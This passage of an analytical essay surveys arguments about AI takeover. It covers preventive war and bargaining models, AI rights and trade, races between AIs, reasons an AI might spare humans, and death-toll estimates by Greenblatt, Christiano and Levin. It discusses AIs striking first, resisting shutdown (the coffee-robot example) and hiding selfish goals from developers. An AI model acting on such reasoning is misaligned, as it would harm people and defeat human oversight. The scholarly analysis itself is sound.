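Once AIs had surpassed humans, human expansion would give an AI a motive for preventive war only if it shifted the balance of power toward humans. Ordinary growth probably wouldn't do that. If human industry grew by 1% a year while the AI's doubled every year, humans would become relatively weaker. Even if human growth somehow cut the AI's chance of winning a war from 0.95 to 0.94, the AI in the two-period example would still have no reason to fight, because it could get almost everything through peace.

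The prospect of a rival AI could make war better than peace for the first AI. Suppose people were about to build a rival that would reduce the first AI's chance of winning a war from 0.95 to 0.5. War now would be worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.8 to the first AI, while peace would be worth at most 1.6. But the first AI could attack only the project, much as Israel bombed a reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

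The AI might instead ask people to give up their chip factories in return for safety. They would then have less to bargain with when the AI asked for something else. Fearon describes a similar difficulty with the Golan Heights, high ground that would give either Israel or its neighbour a military advantage. Whoever gave it up would be weaker in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks the same would be true of an agreement about an AI's off switch or its right to improve itself. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism is behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future power.

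### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law would push humans and AIs towards war. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at any time. The developer would usually want to, since a system that shared 80% of the developer's goals would be more useful than one that shared 40%. The developer would get most of the benefit, but the danger of retaliation by the AI would fall on anyone who might side with the developer, possibly all of humanity.

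They represent this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A human attack could mean shutdown, retraining or total control, and an AI attack could mean anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to aim for permanent victory, because an AI that killed one chief executive would still have to face everyone else. But an AI could win permanently by disempowering humans without exterminating them, so the payoffs in the table don't by themselves imply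 extermination.

The numbers are invented, and only their order affects the result. That order depends on assumptions that might be false, especially that a successful attack is worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects shutdown has little more to fear. A right against arbitrary shutdown might do better. If this right moved 1,500 points from humans to AIs whenever only the humans were aggressive, AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they would obey. Humans would do better by exploiting AIs, which would get them 3,500, than by leaving AIs alone, which would get them 3,000.

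This is fragile, however. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring them. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that made humans poorer.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might give humans the cure for a disease in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But billions of small contracts could make keeping the peace more valuable than winning a war.

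With their numbers, trade would have to add more than 2,000 points to each side's payoff from peace to make peace worth more than a surprise attack. If it added 3,000, peace would be worth 6,000 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side would therefore keep the peace only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. If trade added 7,000, that threshold would fall to about 17%.

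Trade could ease Schelling's problem but not eliminate it, and it helps only while each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to moderately powerful AIs and accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

### Would an AI trade with us?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), replies that ants could be quite useful to us. They could clean places we can't reach or keep other insects off our crops. The main reason we don't trade with them is that we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, whereas people and AIs can already talk to each other. This is a good answer to the claim that a weak party can never have anything to sell, but it doesn't establish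 what human work would be worth.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earn from trading with AIs. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, and an AI can write 100 in that time. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $10,000 because it could be designing medicines, each report takes $100 of its time, so it would gain by paying a person anything less than $100 to write one. If AIs are so plentiful that an hour of their time is worth $1, nobody would pay a person more than a cent for the same report. Both sides can gain from trade in either case, but in the second the person would earn at most a cent an hour, which isn't enough to live on.

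Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic because they think AI labour may become so valuable that AIs leave many tasks to people for a long time. That would require AI labour to stay scarce. But an AI can copy itself as long as it has chips and electricity, so the price of its time could fall towards the cost of running it.

People could then end up like Yudkowsky's horses, unable to produce enough to support themselves. Soares adds that horses survive today mostly because people like them, which isn't a reason to expect trade to protect humans. Even if an AI gained from trading with people, it might gain more by killing them, taking their resources and building a better trading partner.

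*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives a more hopeful analysis of an AI that places no weight on human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. The AI trades if humans can credibly punish theft. If they can't, but can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, a sufficiently patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing.

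Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period from taxes, and s what it can take in each later period after it has ruined people's incentive to work. With δ again measuring patience, it prefers taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 1, the AI chooses taxes as long as it values the next period at least 44% as much as this one. So on this account, full predation happens only if there is no credible punishment, there is no escape and the AI is impatient. The paper warns that making AIs short-sighted for safety could make theft more attractive to them. Greenblatt argued that impatience makes takeover less attractive, and both effects could be real.

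The paper also gives some reason for hope when an AI has only one opportunity to steal. People could produce just enough for themselves, leaving little worth taking, and make more only if the AI paid in advance. They might even pay a self-sufficient AI to stop polluting.

But the model leaves out Soares's main concern, which is that the AI could replace people. Suppose the AI in the example could spend one period clearing people off their land, earning nothing, and then use the land to earn 8 per period instead of 6 from taxes. It would prefer this if it valued income in the next period at more than 75% of income in the present one. Patience then makes people less safe, because a more patient AI is more willing to invest in replacing them. The paper's protections are more convincing for an AI that needs human labour than for one that mainly wants what humans occupy.

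### Getting rich without a war

An AI that didn't need human labour might still have little reason to fight if it could acquire nearly everything lawfully. Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of everything after about 19 years and 90% after 28. At Ord's rate, waiting 28 years to leave for other galaxies would lose about one in 180 million of those within reach. A patient AI might consider that loss much less serious than even a small chance of losing a war. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one defender of the argument accepts that AIs might compromise with people if, as many social scientists think, the losses from war usually outweigh the gains.

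AIs could accumulate wealth lawfully only if people let them own property and keep it. People who saw their share of the world's wealth fall from 99% to 10% would be a declining side, and they would have an obvious reason to confiscate the AIs' wealth while they still could. If they didn't, the AIs could disempower humanity without breaking a law, because people would end up depending on AIs that owned nearly everything and might no longer need them.

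### Races between AIs

Several AIs might also fight each other. Christiano considers this the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In his comment on Soares's post, he says that AIs in conflict might need to grow quickly or seize resources from people to win. A delay of a few days could greatly affect which AI gets the resources, even though it hardly affects the total that AIs can eventually acquire.

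Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one falls a month behind because it protects the human habitat. It will then have half as much industry as its rival, or a third of the total. If they eventually divide everything in proportion to their industry, it will get a third instead of half, a loss of a sixth of everything. An AI without rivals would lose only about one part in 60 billion from the same delay, which is 10 billion times less. Even with a two-day delay, the AI with a rival would lose about 1% of everything.

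An AI racing a rival would have to care a great deal about people to spare them. Even with no wish to harm anyone, it might heat the planet or take over farmland to avoid falling behind. The resulting deaths would be incidental, though the AI might also kill people deliberately if they were helping its rival.

Soares doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive lead. If one AI won within days, the race would end before industry had done much damage, but a race that lasted years between roughly equal AIs would put people in more danger.

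This seems to conflict with *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, which suggests that rivalry between AIs protects people by giving them somewhere else to go. Both could be right, depending on what the AIs wanted. They might compete to treat people well if they wanted human workers, but would race to seize Earth's land and energy if they wanted those. The paper also cites the economist Joshua Gans's argument that an AI might hold back from seizing resources because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs it couldn't control. That could make a race less likely to start, but wouldn't do much to stop one between AIs that were already independent.

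Rival AIs could agree to leave Earth alone. If this delayed them all equally, none would fall behind the others, and together they would give up almost nothing. But each would gain by cheating if the others kept the agreement, so they would have a commitment problem of their own. They might solve it by inspecting each other's factories or computer code. If they couldn't, even an AI that would rather spare people might destroy the conditions they need to live because it expected a rival to do so first.

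## Why an AI in control might spare humans, and estimates of how many would die

If misaligned AIs held effectively all power, a patient AI could keep people alive by giving up less than a billionth of what it could eventually own. It would still need a reason to accept that loss. Researchers have proposed reasons ranging from slight concern for people to payment from aliens, and a few have tried to guess how often such reasons would be enough for an AI to spare humanity.

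### A little concern left over from training

The simplest reason for an AI to spare humans would be that it cares about them slightly. Developers who failed to give an AI the goals they intended might still have left it with a weak interest in human welfare.

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that an AI is fairly likely to care at least a little about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more on many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods who probably don't exist. An AI would know people as its creators and as important actors in its world, and it could come to care a little about them in many different ways. He expects preferences to form messily, leaving few minds with a single simple goal. He could see the chance that an AI would care being as low as 50%, but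 not 10%.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment, at least if the concern has to survive the AI becoming extremely capable and reflecting on its goals. His main worry is that the AI would care about the wrong thing, not that it would care too little. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that many details of human niceness would be different in a very different mind, and that people might not recognize the result as niceness.

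Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something a bit like humans. It might then replace people with an improved version, which he would still count as killing them. He compares this to humans preserving nature but also ending the suffering of wild animals and changing everything else to suit their taste, which would leave an imitation of nature. Similarly, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research points out that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet.

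An AI that cared about humans might still replace us, depending on the kind of concern it had. If it enjoyed having human-like creatures around, it could replace us with better ones, but not if it also gave some weight to what existing creatures want, because we would object. Another commenter, replying to Soares, suggests that an AI might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would have no wish to create humans if there weren't any.

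Greenblatt finds this sort of concern for existing creatures plausible. He asks whether humans who met aliens on another planet would destroy them to use their matter for computers, and he thinks we probably wouldn't. His critics answer that few possible minds would respect existing creatures, and that humans are only one example of a mind that does. Greenblatt replies that humans did develop this respect, however unlikely it seems. One example is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that such concern almost never arises. An AI that learned from human writing is also more like us than a mind chosen at random, though it could learn to describe kindness without having any.

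### How much is a little?

"Slight concern" for humans could mean that an AI might give up a small fraction of whatever it owns to spare them, or that it might value their survival as much as some fixed quantity of other things. If the AI expects to own billions of galaxies, this difference could determine whether any humans survive.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) cites Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one part in five billion, which implies that an AI could reach about 15 billion galaxies. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion.

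An AI that would give up a billionth of everything for people's sake could give up 15 galaxies, much more than it would lose by waiting a month. But a reader of Redwood Research's blog imagines an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. Delay would lose it that many stars in about 14 minutes, so it would not wait a month to spare people, although the reader supposes that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone.

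Another commenter argues similarly that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI choosing what to do with each galaxy might never choose the option that keeps humans alive, even if it mildly liked them.

Greenblatt answers that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up that fraction of its resources. He accepts that an AI caring only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans. But he says that people often care about other things, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. One critic replies that this reluctance reflects a human insensitivity to large numbers, which a superintelligence probably wouldn't share.

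The critics are right that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive would not necessarily do so just because it would lose only a small fraction of its resources. The preference would also have to grow with the AI's wealth or be large enough in absolute terms. But their argument assumes that a superintelligence would value every additional galaxy as much as the first, and nobody knows that it would. In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough about keeping humans alive to use one ten-billionth of its resources on it.

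### Preferences that count against people

Christiano acknowledges that an AI's small preferences can also give it reasons not to spare people. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might not like humans very much.

Because so much of training involves people, it could produce such wishes as well as concern. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes lists distorted versions of goals developers might reward, such as growing the economy, saving the ecosystem, curing cancer or maximizing obedience to the law. An AI might find that it could achieve each of these more fully if there were no humans.

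Greenblatt thinks that motives like these would kill fewer people than industry would, because an AI could usually do what it liked with Earth and keep people somewhere else. He also expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the humans alive now. But if reflection would weaken a specific wish to harm living people, it might also weaken a specific wish to protect them. Only a more general concern, such as respect for any existing creature, would clearly avoid this problem.

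### Selling people to aliens

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive to sell. As it spread through space, it might meet civilizations that cared about species like ours and would pay for living humans. Even a small chance of a sale could be enough. If keeping people alive takes one part in 60 billion of the AI's resources, and it sees a one in 1,000 chance of finding a buyer, it breaks even at a price of one part in 60 million of its resources.

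Soares agrees that an AI might record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone. Commenters on Greenblatt's notes add that some buyers might want people to live freely, while others might prefer specimens for a zoo or an untouched copy in storage. A recording could suit nearly all of these buyers, but most people wouldn't regard being a recording that nobody runs as survival.

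Greenblatt replies that scanning people would delay the AI about as much as sheltering them, because either way it would have to round them up before its industry killed them. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. The reader with the 1,000-point stars is more doubtful, and gives trade with aliens only a 5–10% chance of making an AI care, because the aliens would have to mind the absence of humans in particular, so strongly that a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for it.

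The buyers would also be far away. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light years away, since aliens would probably already own Earth if they were more common. Even if both sides expanded at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would have no interest in a sale that far in the future.

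### Deals with agents the AI can never contact

Two agents can in theory make a deal without communicating if each can work out what the other will do. This is called acausal trade because neither agent affects the other. Suppose humans solve alignment in one world, while in another an AI that wants paperclips takes over. The successful humans would like the people in the other world to live. They could make paperclips on some of their planets, but only if they predict that the AI will spare people in return. If the AI predicts this, it can get more paperclips in total by sparing people. The trade works only if the AI cares about paperclips it will never see and both sides predict each other well.

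Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a looser version of the idea. In a big enough universe, many distant agents would think like the AI. If the AI decided to respect what other agents care about, that would be evidence that these agents were doing the same, and some of them might be helping with its own goals. Christiano thinks ECL is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilization. Soares says ECL has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

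Soares has a more specific objection to trade between worlds, which Matolcsi quotes. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different branches of reality contain different outcomes, so there may be branches where humans succeeded. But these could be extremely rare. If success required 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, the branches where humans succeeded would have about 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight of those where they failed. With 15 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, the successful humans could offer

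1.5 × 10²¹ / 2⁷⁵ ≈ 0.04

stars to each AI, even if they gave away everything they had.

Matolcsi doubts that our chances are anything like that bad. He also thinks the relevant worlds include any civilization roughly like ours, which might have diverged from us 200 years ago and handled AI much better. He expects that humans who succeed at alignment could easily spare one ten-millionth of their resources for such deals. That would compensate the AI for a month's delay as long as humans succeeded at least once for every 6,000 times they failed. People therefore wouldn't need to be very good at alignment for the deal to work, but it is more doubtful whether the AI would be willing to trade this way at all.

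### An AI that might be in a simulation

An AI that had just taken over might also wonder whether its world was real. According to Matolcsi, Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could use this doubt to protect themselves, and Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi gives a detailed version:

1. Future humans who have solved alignment run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool a new AI.
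2. When an AI takes over inside one of them, the simulators watch what it does.
3. If it permanently binds itself not to harm people, and does so before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real, they give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms people or starts testing, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
5. An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it spares people too.

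Suppose a real AI would lose one planet by sparing people, and let p be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation of this kind. Sparing them then gains the AI 10p − (1 − p) planets on average, which is more than zero if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Ten planets wouldn't make up for a month's delay, but Matolcsi would offer enough planets to cover whatever the AI expected to lose. He says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans really would do this.

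One commenter objects that people today can't bind their descendants, just as a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books will ignore the vow when he grows up. Matolcsi shares some of this worry, because surviving humans would no longer be afraid and might prefer to keep the planets. But he thinks a child who solemnly vowed to spend only one hundred-millionth of his future fortune on toys would usually keep his word, and he considers this closer to what he is asking. Another participant adds that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep the promise either, and might spare people in case they did.

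Another commenter imagines that a victorious AI could also run simulations, filling them with young AIs that ignore humans and do well. If AIs win much more often than humans do, they have more resources for such simulations, and a young AI has less reason to think that humans are running its world. The number of simulations would then stop mattering, and what humans could get would depend on how often they win, as in ordinary bargaining. A third commenter calls the simulations mostly a distraction but thinks the trade between worlds could still work. Matolcsi accepts that the two proposals are basically the same.

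He lists other ways the idea could fail. The AI might not take the possibility seriously, might think of too many other beings who could be running the simulation, or might want something so terrible that no decent simulator would provide it. The promise of planets also wouldn't stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction during the takeover, because a slightly better chance of winning the real universe would be worth far more to it.

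### Humans as something to study

Carl Shulman adds, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that people could have some value for science. An AI that expected to meet aliens, for example, might want to know how evolved species think and how they come to build machines like itself. This could be enough to prevent human extinction, but it is a much weaker reason to keep eight billion people alive, because an AI could learn a great deal from a few thousand people and good records of the rest.

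### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Greenblatt made numerical estimates based on these considerations. He counts humans as extinct if a takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He counts someone as dead if the AI, without their informed consent, changes them so drastically that they are effectively a different person, but not if they choose to become an upload.

He begins with industrial growth, which he expects to kill everyone unless the AIs have a reason to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small reason, whether from their own concern or from some kind of trade. But he sees about a 20% chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or in a race. The chance that a small reason exists and is enough is therefore

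0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would sacrifice more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which would probably outweigh impatience or a race. This leads him to lower the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%.

That leaves 28% of takeovers in which nothing reliably protects people from industry. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity at 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. He then adds two other routes:

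| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or drastically change them | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | 24%, which he rounds to 25% |

In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects an average of 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

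Weak motives to spare people do little to prevent deaths from the last two causes. A very weak preference for sparing people wouldn't stop an AI from killing a billion of them if that improved its odds of victory. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average. In the discussion of his notes, he defends this estimate partly by comparing a takeover to human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Critics point out that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI might want neither. Another critic suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

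The 85% estimate affects the results most. The reader who doubted the alien buyers put it at 10–15% at most. At 15%, with everything else in the same proportions, the chance that industry would cause extinction rises from 15% to about 47%, and the chance that it would kill a large share of people rises from 25% to almost 80%. Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of his case for slight concern came from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences. More than half of his case therefore depends on aliens, other worlds or simulators, the parts we know least about.

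His estimates have also changed. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then edited this to about 20%. After discussing his 2025 notes with critics, he raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35% and kept the chance of extinction at around 25%.

### Christiano and Levin

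Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt's 50% is instead the average share of people who would die. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing four billion people, about half of humanity, and otherwise killed nobody, the average share would be about 25%.

Christiano and Greenblatt also disagree about the most likely cause of human deaths. Christiano thinks it is conflict between AIs, while Greenblatt treats such conflict as only one of several exceptions to his argument that even small motives to spare people would usually protect them. Someone who thinks one AI would win quickly and then face no rivals should therefore be more optimistic than Christiano on this point, unless they also think the AI would be completely indifferent to people.

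Levin (2026) is considerably more pessimistic than either. His estimate covers all futures with superintelligence, including those where no takeover happens:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humans left in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

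Levin expects about 89% of people to die if an AI takes over. He differs from Greenblatt mainly in thinking that a death toll between a few people and nearly everyone is unlikely. He expects people to fight back, and he thinks a society's defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep most patients alive until there are too many to treat, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold.

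Levin compares the range of outcomes to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. The comparison is flawed because nobody chooses how many people a plane crash kills. In a war, both sides make choices, and intermediate results are common. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, which would put it in Levin's middle row.

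Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would be very rational. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. An AI in that condition wouldn't compare a month's delay with the number of galaxies it could reach. This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's argument, because tiny motives to spare people protect them only if the AI notices those motives and acts on them.

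The 89% may depend on something simpler, however. Levin doesn't explain how he calculated it, but his other numbers produce it if takeovers make up exactly the first two rows, and about half of people die in the second:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

A takeover that killed fewer than 1% of people would belong in the third row. If such takeovers made up ten of that row's 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70%. So his figure may be high partly because it leaves out most of the takeovers that people would survive.

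### What the numbers are worth

All three estimates are judgements, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI but calls such AI "in a real sense unprecedented". Multiplying guesses together, as Greenblatt does, shows which ones matter most but doesn't make them more accurate.

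Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about the death toll should change few decisions. A takeover would permanently disempower the survivors and probably make the future much worse, whether it killed 25% of people on average or 90%. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point would save 20 million lives on average in the first case and 72 million in the second, and either would justify an enormous effort. Christiano likewise finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Levin agrees that the difference wouldn't change what most people should do.

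It could matter more to someone choosing between preventing takeovers and making them less deadly. Greenblatt notes that some measures might save many lives in failed takeover attempts without preventing a later attempt from succeeding. Defences against engineered diseases could be an example, and they would be worth more if most deaths came from the fighting rather than from industry afterwards.

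These estimates also affect what researchers can honestly tell the public. Shulman tells Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He argues that if near-certain death is a false prediction, using it to win support would be misleading, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replies that he does expect what most people would call death. Greenblatt's estimates support a warning that a takeover could easily kill half of the people now alive, but not a claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

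## Whether the picture of an exterminating AI is anthropomorphic

An AI need not share human motives such as revenge, gratitude and the fear of a surprise attack. Some critics think the exterminating AI is mostly modeled on human conquerors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in his essay for Human Progress, denies that "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors" and says we already know of one highly advanced intelligence without this defect, namely women. Boudry admits in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and don't let other people tamper with their goals. An AI with no desire for conquest could still be dangerous if it defended itself and its goals as firmly as most people do.

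Fiction helps to explain why the idea of an exterminating AI comes to mind so easily, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill almost everyone. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to stop people from shutting it down, which is the same motive that Omohundro gave his chess robot.

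### Where rivalry comes from

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador give a biological argument that this picture is anthropomorphic. They argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AIs never went through natural selection. Intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors dominate one another, so we tend to assume that it comes with a drive to dominate.

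LeCun and Zador think we might see the link between intelligence and dominance differently if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

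Elephants are good evidence that a clever animal need not want to rule. But the claim that intelligence can serve any goal is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, one of the main premises of the argument it is used against. It also implies that an intelligent AI need not be kind. People have killed so many elephants because they wanted ivory and farmland, not because they wanted to outrank them.

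The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AIs will go through natural selection. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, their differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. AIs arguably meet all three conditions, because there are many different systems, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AIs.

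Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. So it matters who controls reproduction, and with AI, developers decide which systems to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers can also borrow ideas from competitors or redesign a system from scratch, which makes the process even less like evolution in nature.

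Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. They also consider an AI that knows what its developers are looking for and hides its selfishness to pass the test, which no dog could do. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection can't be what originally made it selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but an AI might also hide its goals simply because it could achieve more of them if its developers didn't find out. Boudry and Friederich expressly leave this kind of reasoning out of their paper.

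They do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and copy themselves without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't, and warn that AIs able to evolve could be dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence. The copies hardest to delete would leave the most descendants, even if none of them could plan.

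Selection of this kind would produce AI that is very hard to get rid of. It wouldn't obviously produce AI that exterminates humanity, because a strain that killed the people who ran its computers would soon stop reproducing unless it could run the computers itself. But natural selection has no foresight, so a strain could still kill those people and die out as a result.

### Means and ends without a survival instinct

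The main reply to the charge of anthropomorphism is that the arguments about resources and shutdown rely on instrumental goals, not instincts. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

Suppose a robot scores one point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, unless it first presses a button that locks that person in a room. Its expected score is 0.9 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so a robot that picks the option with the higher expected score will press it, even if it feels no fear and doesn't enjoy power.

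But the robot behaves this way because its goal leaves the person out. If locking someone up took more than 0.1 points off its score, it would deliver the coffee and accept the risk. So the robot is a counterexample to the claim that only an evolved creature would protect itself, but we can't infer from it whether developers are likely to build an AI with so little concern for people.

Some critics think self-preservation can't arise this way. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), says an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depended on each other and could fail at any time. He imagines a robot that forgets its skills if it doesn't practise them but overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until the next day.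 On this view, survival has to be an agent's most basic goal and can't be just a means to another goal, such as fetching coffee.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar argument. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, and those that were bad at it left no descendants. An AI doesn't produce its own parts, and data centre staff look after its electricity and cooling. If the power failed, it would just stop. Heylighen concludes that AI lacks the drive for survival and dominance that would make it want to enslave or exterminate us.

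This may be a good theory of what it takes to care about one's own existence, but the argument about shutdown requires much less. Some anti-ship missiles swerve to avoid a ship's defences and then blow themselves up when they reach it. These missiles are dangerous to the sailors even though nothing in them values survival.

The missile also stops protecting itself once it reaches the ship, and developers could try to limit an AI's self-protection in the same way. Boudry recommends giving AIs only conditional and temporary goals, which apply while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. He points out that no chess program resists when you unplug it, even if it is about to checkmate you. This shows that a very capable program can have a narrow goal. But a chess program models only the board and can choose only chess moves, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that knows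 it can be unplugged and can act to prevent it.

Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown would set the AI's reward to zero. But if an AI that accepted shutdown halfway through a job also got zero, it would have nothing to lose by resisting, and any chance of going unnoticed would give it a reason to try.

### Which motives need a human-like mind

Most of the proposed motives for killing people would make sense for a mind very unlike ours:

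| Motive | What the AI would need | Does it need human-like psychology? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking land or energy | A use for them, and too little concern for people | No |
| Avoiding shutdown | A goal that it can't achieve while switched off | No |
| Preventing a rival AI | A goal that the rival would interfere with | No |
| Striking first | An expectation that people will attack | No, though panic would make it more likely |
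| Status | A wish to rank above others | Yes |
| Hatred or revenge | A wish to harm people for its own sake | Something close to it |

The word "fear" can mean a feeling or an expectation. Schelling's householder may shoot the burglar in panic, or because he has calmly worked out that the burglar is probably about to shoot him. An AI would need only that calculation to act the same way. A calm AI might be better than a frightened person at noticing that the burglar would rather leave, but this wouldn't help if the AI had good reason to expect an attack.

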